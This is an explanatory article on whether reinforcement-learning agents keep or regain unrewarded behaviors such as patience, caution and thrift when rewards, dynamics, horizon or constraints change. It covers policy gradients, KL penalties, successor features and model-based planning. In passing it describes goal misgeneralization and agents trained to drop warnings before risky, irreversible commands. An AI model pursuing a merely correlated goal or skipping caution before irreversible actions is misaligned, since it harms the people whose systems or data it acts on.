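# Behaviors Never Rewarded in Training and Whether Agents Acquire Them When Conditions Change

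## What it means for a behavior to go unrewarded until conditions change

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions followed by high reward become more frequent. An *unrewarded behavior* is one that never raised the reward in training. A *regime change* is a change in rewards, dynamics, time span or constraints that makes such a behavior advantageous. Whether the agent then shows the behavior, and how soon, matters in practice because designers often train agents in settings that don't reward waiting, caution or thrift, then deploy them where these behaviors are very valuable.

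### A delivery robot

Engineers might train a robot to carry parcels around a large building by running it in ten-minute simulations. In these simulations, the battery refills automatically, the parcels cannot break, and each delivery earns one point. They might then send the robot out on eight-hour shifts with boxes of glassware and one battery charge per shift.

The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick its next movement. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights. An *episode* is one ten-minute run, and a *rollout* is the record of one attempt at it. Between episodes, the simulator performs a *reset*, which puts the robot back at the depot with whole parcels and a full battery. The reset also erases the effects of the robot's mistakes, so none of them last longer than ten minutes.

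In a hypothetical ten-minute episode, a delivery robot driving at full speed takes 60 seconds per trip and delivers ten parcels. Driving gently, it takes 80 seconds per trip and delivers seven. It can also ring for a porter and wait eight minutes for a side door to open. Every trip after that takes 45 seconds, but the robot only has time to deliver two parcels.

On the real job the sums come out the other way:

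- **Patience.** Leaving the battery aside, an eight-hour shift holds 480 trips by the old route and 629 after the wait for the porter. The wait breaks even at 32 minutes, more than three times the length of a training episode.
- **Saving.** If one charge covers 200 fast trips or 300 gentle ones, the gentle robot delivers 300 parcels and the fast one stops at 200, less than halfway through the shift.
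- **Caution.** Say a broken box earns nothing and costs as much as four deliveries earn. Gentle driving, if it breaks nothing, then pays as soon as fast driving breaks more than one box in twenty.

No rollout from training contains any sign of this.

### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model reaches the same position in more steps. Developers first pretrain it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. They then fine-tune it on examples of instructions with good answers, and after that they train it with reinforcement learning. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the standard reinforcement learning terms to language models: the policy is the model, an action is the next token, and an episode is one whole response. The reward is typically zero until the end of the response, when a checker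 or a learned scoring model grades it.

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) distinguishes agentic tasks from answering a single question because they take many steps in an environment the model sees only in part. Software repair is a good example. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that reads files, edits them and runs commands over dozens of turns, after which a test program scores the whole rollout 1 or 0. This *correctness-only reward* includes no penalty for the time or tokens used or the risks taken along the way.

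The same scheme can train a model to run a robot. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, Si, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write control programs for simulated robot arms, with task success as the only reward. Practice on 45 task instances raised its success rate on unseen ones from 18.8% to 44.1%. Training like this doesn't reward an agent for using fewer resources to finish a task.

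Language agents have resets too. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system must preserve, reset or discard the software environment after each rollout so that one attempt cannot contaminate the next. This is sound engineering, but it also means that an *irreversible action*, one whose effects the agent cannot undo from within the task, does no lasting harm in such a sandbox. An agent that deletes the wrong directory loses at most one point, and the directory is restored for the next rollout.

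### Neutral, costly or never tried

A behavior can fail to raise the reward in more than one way, and the differences matter for what training leaves behind.

An unrewarded behavior may be *neutral*. For example, two corridors of equal length may lead to the same office, one smooth and one bumpy. If the parcels are unbreakable, both routes earn the same reward, which gives the robot no reason to prefer either. The behavior may *lower the reward*, like gentle driving, which loses three parcels per episode. Or the agent may *never have tried* it. If the robot has a power-saving switch but never presses it in any rollout, the scores contain no information about the switch.

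Patience, caution and saving usually reduce an agent's reward even when the scoring rule doesn't mention them, because they take up steps and nearly every training setup limits steps. In *BuggyMLE* (2026), a set of machine-learning engineering tasks with planted bugs, an episode ends when the agent runs out of turns, tokens or clock time, and the scorer grades whatever the container holds at that moment. Some setups are harsher. Yang and colleagues describe a method called ThinkPrune that gives zero reward to any response over a token limit and lowers the limit as training goes on. A discount factor, which shrinks a reward for every step of delay, would reduce the reward further, but nearly all language-model training does without one.

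However, the scoring rule alone does not show which behaviors are rewarded. In one of the runs by Du and colleagues, the share of rollouts in which the agent reread a file after changing it rose from 73.6% to 98.1%. The number of files it examined before its first edit rose from 3.5 to 6.9, and turns per rollout from 46.6 to 83.1. The scoring formula did not reward rereading directly. Rereading presumably caught errors that would have failed the tests, although the run does not isolate the cause. If so, it was rewarded indirectly. But the tests checked only whether the repair worked, so pausing to warn a repository's owner before a risky command would have used a turn without improving the agent's score.

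Saving tokens is slightly different from saving energy, because the robot saves energy by taking longer, while the coding agent saves tokens by doing less. The coding agent's mean response length in that run grew from 43,500 to 90,900 tokens. An agent that stopped early to save tokens would have skipped some of the checking, so it would probably have succeeded less often.

### What can change

Four kinds of regime change recur, and the robot can meet any of them:

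- **Reward:** the company starts to deduct points for late-night noise.
- **Dynamics** (how the world responds to actions): a dropped box now breaks.
- **Horizon** (how far ahead consequences count): the shift lasts eight hours instead of ten minutes.
- **Constraints:** the company allows one battery charge per shift.

A change of one kind can often be described as another. For instance, a battery limit becomes a matter of dynamics once the charge level counts as part of the robot's state. The labels are still useful because a tester who uses them has to say what changed. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) includes all four in its account of a changing decision process, along with changes in what the agent can observe and which actions it has. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo,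 Santos and colleagues, 2026) uses a different list, which adds the starting state and the hardware or numerical precision used to run the policy. Wibowo et al. object to the habit of calling a method "robust" after testing it on one or two changes.

Their reanalysis of published results supports their claim. In a driving simulator, the score of a method called SVEA did not drop under mild changes of weather and light, but it fell by about 96% on unfamiliar road layouts. Both tests altered the scene at the start of an episode, so robustness failed to carry over even within one category. Real deployments, like the robot's, tend to combine several changes, and a single success rate on the new job will not show which of them lowered performance.

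### Three meanings of "acquire"

Does the robot acquire gentle driving on the new job? That depends on what happens on its first morning with the glassware.

The agent may drive gently from the first box, before anything has broken, which is *immediate transfer*. Researchers call the general problem zero-shot generalization because, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, the agent gets no practice episodes in the new setting.

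The robot may instead break two boxes and slow down for the rest of the shift with its weights unchanged, which is called *in-context adaptation*. Run and Ding write such a policy as π_θ(a_t | o_t, C_t), the probability of action a at time t given the current observation o and a context C that holds recent experience, while the weights θ stay fixed. The robot can adapt this way only if its network receives a record of the breakages. A language agent that writes notes after one task and reads them before the next also adapts in context, since the notes change its input but not its weights.

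Or the robot may keep breaking boxes until the engineers *retrain* it by updating its weights on recordings from the new job. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes retraining as the classic workflow, in which developers typically train a new agent when the task changes and the old skills become obsolete.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another. An agent may fail in the first episode after a change but recover after a thousand more episodes of training, or it may cope at first but be unable to learn from its mistakes. In a small experiment, Wibowo and colleagues trained three standard algorithms to reach a target in a grid, changed one feature of the environment at episode 250, and continued training for 150 more episodes. When the obstacles began to move, A2C improved briefly and then declined, so testing only the first few episodes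 would have given a misleadingly good result. DQN got back close to its earlier success rate, while PPO recovered little. Because the weights kept changing throughout, these results measure retraining and don't show how a frozen copy of any of the three would have performed.

Some systems appear to combine immediate transfer with retraining. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, trained agents in sandboxes where a catastrophe, such as a crash, did not end the episode, then moved them to a setting where it did. Their agent acts cautiously from the start in the new setting, which looks like immediate transfer, and then improves by updating its model of the environment from what it encounters, which is retraining. However, the early caution comes from a planning rule that the designers switch on for the new setting,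 not from an aversion learned in training. The rule uses predictions the agent learned to make in training, and scores each plan by its worse predicted outcomes or by its predicted chance of catastrophe.

### Lacking an ability and not using it

An agent that doesn't show a behavior may be unable to produce it, or may be able to but not do it. If the robot already slows down for crowded doorways, it can drive gently but has no tendency to do so for glass. The robot has never pressed the power-saving switch, however, and has no record of what the switch does. A changed instruction might be enough to make it drive gently around glass, but it would need practice or an explanation to learn to use the switch.

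Failure on the new job does not show which case holds. Run and Ding warn against blaming a lack of capacity when a fixed model fails after a reward switch. The model may have received the wrong evidence in its context, or its training may never have included a case where old evidence no longer applied.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide a real case where the question is hard to settle. They compared a small language model before and after reinforcement learning with a generous *budget* (limit on turns). They then cut the budget and stated the new limit in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of tasks the model solved at least once in eight attempts.

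| Task | Quarter budget, before training | Quarter budget, after | Full budget, before | Full budget, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 30.3 | 28.7 | 61.6 | 72.4 |
| Programming | 34.0 | 29.2 | 48.3 | 59.0 |
| Tool calls | 3.0 | 2.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 |
| Database queries | 23.1 | 23.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |

Training helped on every task when the agent had plenty of turns. With a quarter as many turns, it helped on none and visibly hurt performance in programming, though any other losses were small. Zhu and colleagues then compared the next moves of both versions of the model in identical situations. The trained version chose better in only 46.8% of programming situations and 42.8% of navigation ones, but those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7% when the researchers planted an error just beforehand. A plausible reading is that an agent with room to retry learns to recover from mistakes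 more than to avoid them. Getting the first move right is a form of caution, and it earned little extra reward when the agent could easily try again. Zhu and colleagues note that this could cause harm in financial and database operations, where some actions allow no second try.

These scores cannot show whether the trained model can no longer make a careful first move or has merely stopped choosing to. The prompt stated how many turns remained, which was a reason for care but only an indirect request for it, and this was not enough to restore an advantage. A better test would directly ask both the trained model and the original model for their most careful first move and compare the results.

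## What training does to behaviors that earn nothing

Most reinforcement learning of language models updates the policy with one rule, the *policy gradient*. For a single choice, the rule is simple enough to work out by hand. It largely predicts which unrewarded behaviors persist through training and how quickly the others can return.

### The push on one action

An agent in a given situation chooses among several actions. Its network assigns each action a a number z(a), its *logit*, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

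π(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ_b exp(z(b))

Let Q(a) be the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a, and let V be the average of Q over the policy's own choices, Σ_b π(b)·Q(b). Training moves the logits in the direction that raises V fastest. Raising z(a) slightly increases π(a) at the rate π(a)·(1 − π(a)) and lowers every other π(b) at the rate π(a)·π(b), since the probabilities must still add up to 1. Adding up the effects on V gives:

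∂V/∂z(a) = π(a)·(Q(a) − V)

The term in brackets is the *advantage*, or how much better an action does than the policy's average. The push on an action therefore depends on both its advantage and how often the policy already takes it. Yang and colleagues give the general form, which sums the same kind of term over every step of an episode.

For the delivery robot, fast driving earns ten parcels per episode and gentle driving earns seven. If the robot drives gently 10% of the time, V is 9.7 and the push on gentle driving is 0.1 × (7 − 9.7) = −0.27. Once gentle driving has fallen to 1%, the push is only about −0.03. Training therefore suppresses gentle driving more slowly as it becomes rarer. With two actions and exact updates, going from 1% to 0.1% takes roughly ten times as long as going from 10% to 1%.

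The same factor slows the behavior's recovery. If breakable cargo later makes gentle driving better by three parcels, gentle driving takes as long to climb from 0.1% back to 10% as it took to fall. Practical algorithms rescale the advantage, which changes these times, but training still reinforces a rare behavior only weakly at first.

A correctness-only reward also discourages abstention (declining to answer), since abstaining earns 0 while even a poor guess earns something on average. Zhu and colleagues observed a less obvious case when they trained a programming agent on whole-task success alone. Over the run, the task reward rose by 0.331, while the average quality of single steps, which they measured but did not reward, fell by 0.097.

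### Behaviors that cost nothing

When every available action earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy gradient doesn't change how likely the policy is to choose each one. Usually, though, the policy still has some worse actions to unlearn.

Suppose the robot takes a smooth corridor 60% of the time, an equally fast bumpy one 30%, and a slow detour 10%. Both corridors beat the average, so training pushes both up, but it pushes the smooth one twice as hard because the robot uses it twice as often. By the time the detour has fallen to 1%, the formula gives 79% for the smooth corridor and 20% for the bumpy one, which has lost a third of its share even though taking it never lost the robot a parcel.

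*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) derives this feedback and concludes that collapse onto a few outcomes is inevitable under the ordinary objective. In one of the paper's tests, a grid world with four equally good regions, a standard algorithm put most of its probability on a single region, even with a bonus for varied behavior. But collapse may not be inevitable in a real training run. As the detour disappears, both corridors' advantages shrink toward zero, so the drift slows and training may well stop while the agent still uses the bumpy corridor.

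Neutral behaviors can also move for a reason that has nothing to do with their own rewards. A neural network does not keep a separate logit for every action in every situation, so an update on one rollout changes the probability of others. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, write the first-order effect of an update on rollout j as:

Δ log π(i) ≈ η·A_j·K_ij

η is the learning rate, A_j is the reward signal for rollout j, and K_ij measures how much rollouts i and j depend on the same weights in the same direction. On a set of mathematics problems, K was much more strongly positive between solutions that used the same method than between solutions that used different methods. If the robot uses the same weights to slow down for doorways and for glass, penalizing slowness at doorways will also make it rougher with glass, even though no glass appeared in training.

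*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows that, in a simplified classification model, exact policy gradients keep equally correct answers equally likely if they start that way, but training on a finite sample of prompts introduces differences in their probabilities. The feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe can then enlarge a lead that one answer gained by chance.

### Behaviors the agent never tries

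The formula gives the average update. In practice, an algorithm estimates that average from rollouts, and a behavior that appears in none of them contributes nothing to the estimate.

Many of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which runs the policy several times on the same task and uses the group's mean reward in place of V. If the robot doesn't press its power-saving switch in any of those runs, GRPO doesn't reinforce pressing it, even after the company introduces a battery limit that makes pressing it the best action available.

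A behavior with probability p appears at least once in a group of eight rollouts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^8:

| Probability per rollout | Share of groups containing it | Groups per appearance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | about 2 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 13 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 125 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0008% | 125,000 |

Suppose that after the regime change the old behavior earns 0 and the new one earns 1. If none of the eight rollouts in a group shows the new behavior, all the rewards are 0 and there is no update. If one does, the mean reward is 1/8, so that rollout gets an advantage of 7/8 and each of the others gets −1/8. Retraining works well from then on, since each success makes the next more likely. The new behavior's rate at the end of the old training mostly determines how long the engineers wait for the first success.

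This reduces patience more than it reduces single-step behaviors. Suppose the robot decides once a minute whether to keep waiting for the porter, and continues with probability one half each time. It completes the eight-minute wait once in 256 attempts. If training lowers the probability of continuing to one fifth, it completes the wait about once in 390,000 attempts. The robot still waits for one minute fairly often, but a one-minute wait earns nothing in the new regime either.

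Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found a similar barrier in three small language models on synthetic tasks that chain simple operations. Some models could perform every operation reliably but still failed to improve under reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution during training. After a modest amount of supervised practice at combining the operations, the models occasionally produced complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then led to large gains. A similar remedy for the robot would be to demonstrate a few full waits, or temporarily reward partial ones, before relying on trial and error.

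### When training penalizes leaving the reference model

Many developers subtract a penalty when the policy departs from the *reference model*, the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The usual penalty is the *KL divergence*, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities and equals zero when they agree. The objective becomes:

E[R(a)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to add up to 1, gives the best possible policy:

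π*(a) ∝ π_ref(a)·exp(R(a)/β)

For any two behaviors a and b, the odds under this policy are the reference odds multiplied by exp((R(a) − R(b))/β). GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that two behaviors with the same reward therefore keep exactly their reference odds, whatever the penalty's strength. But small differences in reward can become large differences in probability. With β = 0.01, earning 0.05 less reward divides a behavior's odds by e^5, or about 150.

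This reduction in odds worsens the sampling problem. A careful step that the reference model takes 10% of the time starts with odds of 1 to 9. After the reduction, it occurs in about 0.07% of rollouts, and the share of eight-rollout groups that contain it drops from 57% to 0.6%. A 0.05 loss of reward is one lost success in twenty, which a developer reading a training curve could easily miss. At β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues use to illustrate weak regularization, the same loss would divide the odds by e^50, and the step would effectively disappear.

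A strong penalty preserves existing behaviors but makes rare ones harder to establish. If β = 0.1 and the reference model shows a behavior once in a million attempts, the optimal policy shows it only about 2% of the time, even when that behavior always earns 1 and everything else earns 0. *SAGE* (2026) describes the same effect in mathematical reasoning, where the penalty suppresses unusual approaches even when they succeed. A developer who retrains after a regime change might therefore do better with a new reference model that already shows the behavior at a reasonable rate.

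Real training may not reach this optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that for small β the network may be unable to represent the ideal policy. Optimization then tends toward a policy that repeats a few correct outputs, which would also eliminate neutral behaviors that the formula preserves.

### What a language model already knows

An agent trained from scratch begins with random weights. If training never favored gentle driving, its network has no other source for the behavior.

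Pretraining shapes a language model's policy before reinforcement learning starts. The pretraining text includes accounts of deleted databases, advice to make a backup first, recipes with long resting times and tips for saving a phone's battery. Behaviors such as asking before a risky command therefore have some probability before the first reward, so the model can have learned a behavior that was never rewarded. The reference odds in the formula above represent this effect of pretraining.

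Those odds also depend on the prompt. A coding model might almost never ask for confirmation in a disposable sandbox but often ask when the prompt mentions a live customer database. Training in the sandbox directly changes how often the model asks there, but it changes how often the model asks in the live database case only through shared weights. The rate in the new setting is the one that matters for retraining, and it may be much higher than the rate in the training logs.

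In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) showed how much the starting policy matters. They trained two language models of about three billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Both models began with similarly low scores, but after the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

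Before this training, Qwen's answers already contained more *verification* (checking an intermediate result), *backtracking* (abandoning an approach that fails), subgoal setting, and working backward from the target than Llama's. To test whether these habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Llama on worked examples that displayed them, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then matched Qwen, even when every worked example ended in a wrong answer, so the habits mattered more than the solutions. Llama stayed at about 30 to 35% when the examples were instead padded to the same length with meaningless filler, which rules out longer answers as the explanation.

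They then continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text rich in the four habits. After reinforcement learning, Llama again performed about as well as Qwen. Similar text with the habits filtered out gave little improvement.

In the same experiment, when the examples displayed all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking and reduced subgoals and working backward. Yet each of the reduced habits persisted when the examples paired it with backtracking alone. Whether a behavior survives seems to depend partly on which other behaviors can serve the same purpose. The experiment used one puzzle and two small models, and the habits that grew did so because they helped solve the puzzle, so it offers only indirect evidence about caution that earns no reward.

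Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a four-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on 120 competition problems. Training raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, and the number of times the model wrote "Wait" in a response from 0.3 to 5.7. They then had the original model write each answer, but substituted the trained model's top choice of token wherever it differed from the original model's. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain in accuracy.

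The untrained model could write the checks, but most of the benefit came from choosing well at particular moments. Forcing its answers to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain, but inserting words like "Wait" by fixed rules failed to reproduce the rest. Something similar may be true of caution, where a system prompt that demands confirmation before every command would make an agent ask mostly when it didn't need to.

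### How far training moves a model

If a behavior comes from pretraining, whether it survives depends on how much reinforcement learning disturbs what the model already learned. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) made the best-known measurement of this in *RL's Razor*. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a seven-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each task they compared reinforcement learning, with a success-or-failure reward and no KL penalty, against supervised fine-tuning on given answers. They repeated this with dozens of settings, then tested skills the new task did not involve, such as general knowledge and programming for the language model and opening drawers for the robot.

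When both methods performed equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old skills nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning weakened them. The KL divergence between the old and new models, measured only on the new task, predicted how much of the old skills was lost. A simple curve fitted to this divergence explained 96% of the variation in that loss in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models.

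Shenfeld and colleagues traced the difference to *on-policy* training, in which the model learns from its own attempts. An algorithm that only imitated the model's own successes preserved old skills about as well as GRPO. Supervised training preserved them even better when its answers were constructed to stay as close as possible to the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues also proved, for a success-or-failure reward and under simplifying assumptions, that policy-gradient training converges to the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting one among those that always succeed.

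When the network can represent that policy, it produces the original model's rollouts with the failures removed. Suppose a coding agent pauses to warn the repository's owner in 20% of its rollouts, and that rollouts with a warning succeed 50% of the time, while those without one succeed 60% of the time. Keeping only the successes lowers the share with a warning from 20% to about 17%.

This is far milder than the 150-fold cut in the previous calculation because here the agent can learn to succeed in rollouts where it gives a warning, so warning doesn't lower its reward in the end. If a warning always uses up a turn that the agent sometimes needs, and no later skill can make up for it, then every perfect policy omits the warning and training suppresses it.

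The skills that Shenfeld and colleagues tested were also unrelated to the new task. Their result gives some reason to expect a cautious habit to persist in situations that never come up in training, but it is weaker evidence about caution that competes with the reward in every episode.

Later studies agree in part. In a small replication, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports a light reinforcement-learning run that raised a mathematics score from 0.448 to 0.472 and lowered other skills by only 0.002 on average. But three training methods that moved the model almost equally far, as measured by a distance other than KL, caused quite different losses in other skills, so distance alone did not explain the losses. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the usual KL penalty compares the models only on the current task's inputs, so it protects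 older behavior only if the old and new inputs are similar enough.

Longer training reduces diversity more. Huang and colleagues observed runs in two model families, across five training recipes, where accuracy rose and then abruptly collapsed. Two of the recipes penalized divergence from a reference. Prompts that asked for different solution methods no longer reliably produced them. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that replaying the model's earlier successes during training preserved more of the range of problems it could solve given many attempts. Developers could try replay to preserve unrewarded behaviors, but they would first have to choose which old rollouts to include.

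### New behaviors or old ones made frequent

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can create new behaviors. If it only makes existing behaviors more common, engineers who retrain an agent after conditions change will need another source for any behavior the agent lacked at the start.

Much of the dispute is about pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but the original models solved more when k was large. The original models could also already produce the solutions that the trained models found. These results suggest that training made the models produce existing solutions more reliably and lose a few.

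Results differ for agents that take many steps. Zhu and colleagues found that their trained agents stayed ahead of the original model as k grew. The original model gave the trained agent's individual actions only slightly lower probability than its own. Over a whole successful rollout, these small differences added up, and the logarithm of the probability ratio between the trained and original models reached about 228. Like the eight-minute wait, a sequence can consist of familiar steps and still be one that the original model would essentially never produce.

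Controlled experiments suggest that a model must already have the component skills before training can teach it to combine them. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that when a model had these skills, the trained version stayed ahead of the original at up to 512 attempts. When it lacked them, the original caught up by 32 attempts. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) removed every Countdown puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C, along with longer puzzles built on that form. A small Qwen model trained on the rest still learned to solve the missing kind. The original model could write such expressions but almost never matched them to the right puzzles, even with 512 times the training budget.

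Qu argues that both camps are right about different starting points. If complete solutions already occur, training amplifies them. If only the parts occur, training may combine them, as long as a complete attempt eventually appears. If a part is missing, the model needs other instruction first. This seems the most sensible reading of the evidence, although the boundaries between these cases depend on how many rollouts a developer can run.

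All these experiments concern skills that raised the training reward. The withheld Countdown pattern comes closest to an unrewarded behavior, and the model acquired it because its parts were rewarded elsewhere. By analogy, a robot rewarded for moving smoothly around people might handle glass well on its first day. The power-saving switch can't be acquired this way because none of its parts were rewarded.

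### Equal scores, different policies

The training reward doesn't determine what happens to neutral and untried behaviors. If the robot faces twenty yes-or-no choices that don't affect deliveries, about a million policies earn the same score. The starting weights, the order of the episodes and random sampling determine which one training produces. Shenfeld and colleagues created a small version of this situation in their image experiment, where the model had to name any even digit when shown a picture of an even one. It could score perfectly by always answering "4" or by using all five even digits.

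D'Amour and colleagues (2020) stated this problem in its general form in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is *underspecified* when it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source. They trained sets of models for uses including image recognition and medical prediction, varying only details such as the random seed within each set. The models in a set performed equally well on the standard test but differently on tests that imitated real use.

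Behaviors that reduce reward are different, because training selects against them. The ten-minute simulation clearly specifies fast driving, which is wrong for glassware, and running more random seeds would produce more fast drivers. More seeds could help with the two corridors, where one robot might favor the smooth route and another, trained identically except for its seed, might favor the bumpy one, with each delivering ten parcels per episode. Engineers could test both robots with a box of glasses and keep the better one. Underspecification can also lead to *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that merely coincided with the intended one in training.

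## What an agent must already know to change without retraining

Two robots with the same training score may have learned different things about the building. One may have learned only how to rank its moves in each place, while the other has learned a map. Their behavior can look identical until the rewards change. Then the robot with the map may find the new best route on its first try, while the other keeps taking the old one.

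### Three kinds of memory in a small maze

Suppose a robot starts at a junction. The left corridor leads to a depot, where a delivery earns 5, and the right corridor leads to a resting place, which earns 0. One move takes the robot into a corridor. The next takes it either to the far end, where the episode stops, or back to the junction. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so each move of delay cuts a reward's value by a tenth. In training, the robot learns to go left, and to turn back if it is in the right corridor.

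The resting place then becomes worth 10. An engineer carries the robot there, lets it collect the 10, and returns it to the junction. The robot has now received the new reward but has never traveled to it.

A *model-free* agent stores an expected discounted reward, Q, for each action in each place. At the junction, it has stored 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for left and 0.9³ × 5 ≈ 3.6 for right, because from the right corridor it would turn around and make the delivery anyway. Collecting a reward of 10 at the resting place doesn't change either number, so the robot still goes left. It will switch only after it has walked to the resting place on its own, probably several times, and the new value has passed back to the junction.

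A *model-based* agent stores where each move leads and the reward at each place. It updates one entry, the reward at the resting place, and plans again. Turning right is now worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Turning left is worth only 0.9³ × 10 = 7.3, because the best plan from the left corridor is to turn back and head for the resting place. So the robot turns right immediately.

*Successor features* fall between the two. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe each move by a list of features φ and write the reward as a weighted sum of them:

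r = φ·w

In the maze, φ has two entries, one for arriving at the depot and one for arriving at the resting place. The weights w are (5, 0) in training and (5, 10) afterwards. The agent stores the discounted total of each feature that it expects after taking action a in place s and then following its policy:

ψ(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]

Since w is the same at every step, it factors out of the sum:

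Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w

When the rewards change, the agent only has to replace w, but ψ still describes what happens under the policy the agent followed while learning it. If the robot learned ψ while making deliveries, it has stored (0.9, 0) for left and (0.73, 0) for right. The second entries are zero because the delivery policy never ends at the resting place, so multiplying them by 10 still gives zero. If it learned ψ while wandering at random, it has stored about (0.60, 0.15) for left and (0.15, 0.60) for right, and the new weights favor right.

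| What the robot stored | Value of left | Value of right | First move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action values (model-free) | 4.5 | 3.6 | Left |
| Successor features, learned while delivering | 4.5 | 3.6 | Left |
| Successor features, learned while wandering | 4.5 | 6.8 | Right |
| Transitions and rewards (model-based) | 7.3 | 9.0 | Right |

The wandering robot undervalues the resting place because its ψ is based on the assumption that it will keep wandering, but it still ranks the two moves correctly.

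### When the best policy or the building changes

Barreto and colleagues reduce this dependence on one policy by storing successor features for several policies. The agent evaluates every stored policy under the new w and takes the action with the highest value under any of them. Barreto and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as the best stored policy, minus 2/(1 − γ) times the largest error in the stored values, or 20 times that error when γ is 0.9. If an earlier cleaning job had rewarded the robot for visiting the resting place, the robot would now turn right. If every stored policy only makes deliveries, the proof guarantees nothing better than a delivery.

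A change in the building causes a different failure. Suppose the wandering robot has begun to visit the resting place, and someone locks the door at the end of the right corridor. An engineer puts the robot in that corridor, where it finds the door locked. A model-based robot changes one transition in its model, plans again from the junction and goes left. The successor-feature robot corrects ψ for the corridor, but its ψ for the junction still includes the old 0.60 visits to the resting place, so it turns right and walks to the locked door.

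Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, tested how simulated agents in mazes responded to a new reward and to a blocked passage. In the reward test, each agent explored at random, then learned about the reward by being placed on it. An agent that stored a successor representation (the version of successor features that counts visits to each place) took the shortest path to the reward on its first attempt. A simpler agent that stored values and looked one step ahead did not. When the researchers blocked a passage instead, the successor agent headed for the barrier, while a fully model-based agent took the detour. They tried a wide range of learning rates and other settings, but none made a failing agent succeed.

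Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, explain the limit in terms of what a representation can predict. Ordinary successor features predict the value of one policy, so an agent has to relearn them to find the best policy for a new task. A representation that predicts the rewards of any sequence of actions doesn't depend on a policy, and they show it can carry over to tasks with different transitions as well as different rewards.

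### Planners that fail to replan

An agent that has a model may still use it poorly. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) built a test with two goals, one worth 4 and the other 2. After the agent learned to seek the first goal, they cut its reward to 1. They then trained the agent only in a small zone around that goal, which it could not leave without ending the episode. An agent that plans properly should now head for the other goal from almost anywhere outside that zone.

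Three simple planners learned the original task about equally well, but only one adapted to the change. It predicted one step ahead and kept updating its values for locations throughout the maze. Another updated only the value of its current location, so its values for the rest of the maze stayed out of date. The third predicted two steps ahead on the assumption that the second step would follow the old policy. The two planners that failed mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing. A model-free agent did better than either by walking to the old goal and collecting a reward of 1.

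Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn neural-network models from images, on a simulated arm with two targets, and neither adapted. Both systems learn from a large store of past experience. When the researchers kept the old data, DreamerV2 continued to overestimate the devalued target. Clearing the store when the task changed let it learn the new reward, but it forgot the rewards everywhere else. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) reports a remedy that discards old experience only where nearby new experience contradicts or replaces it. With suitably small neighborhoods, DreamerV2 adapted on a version of the same arm task.

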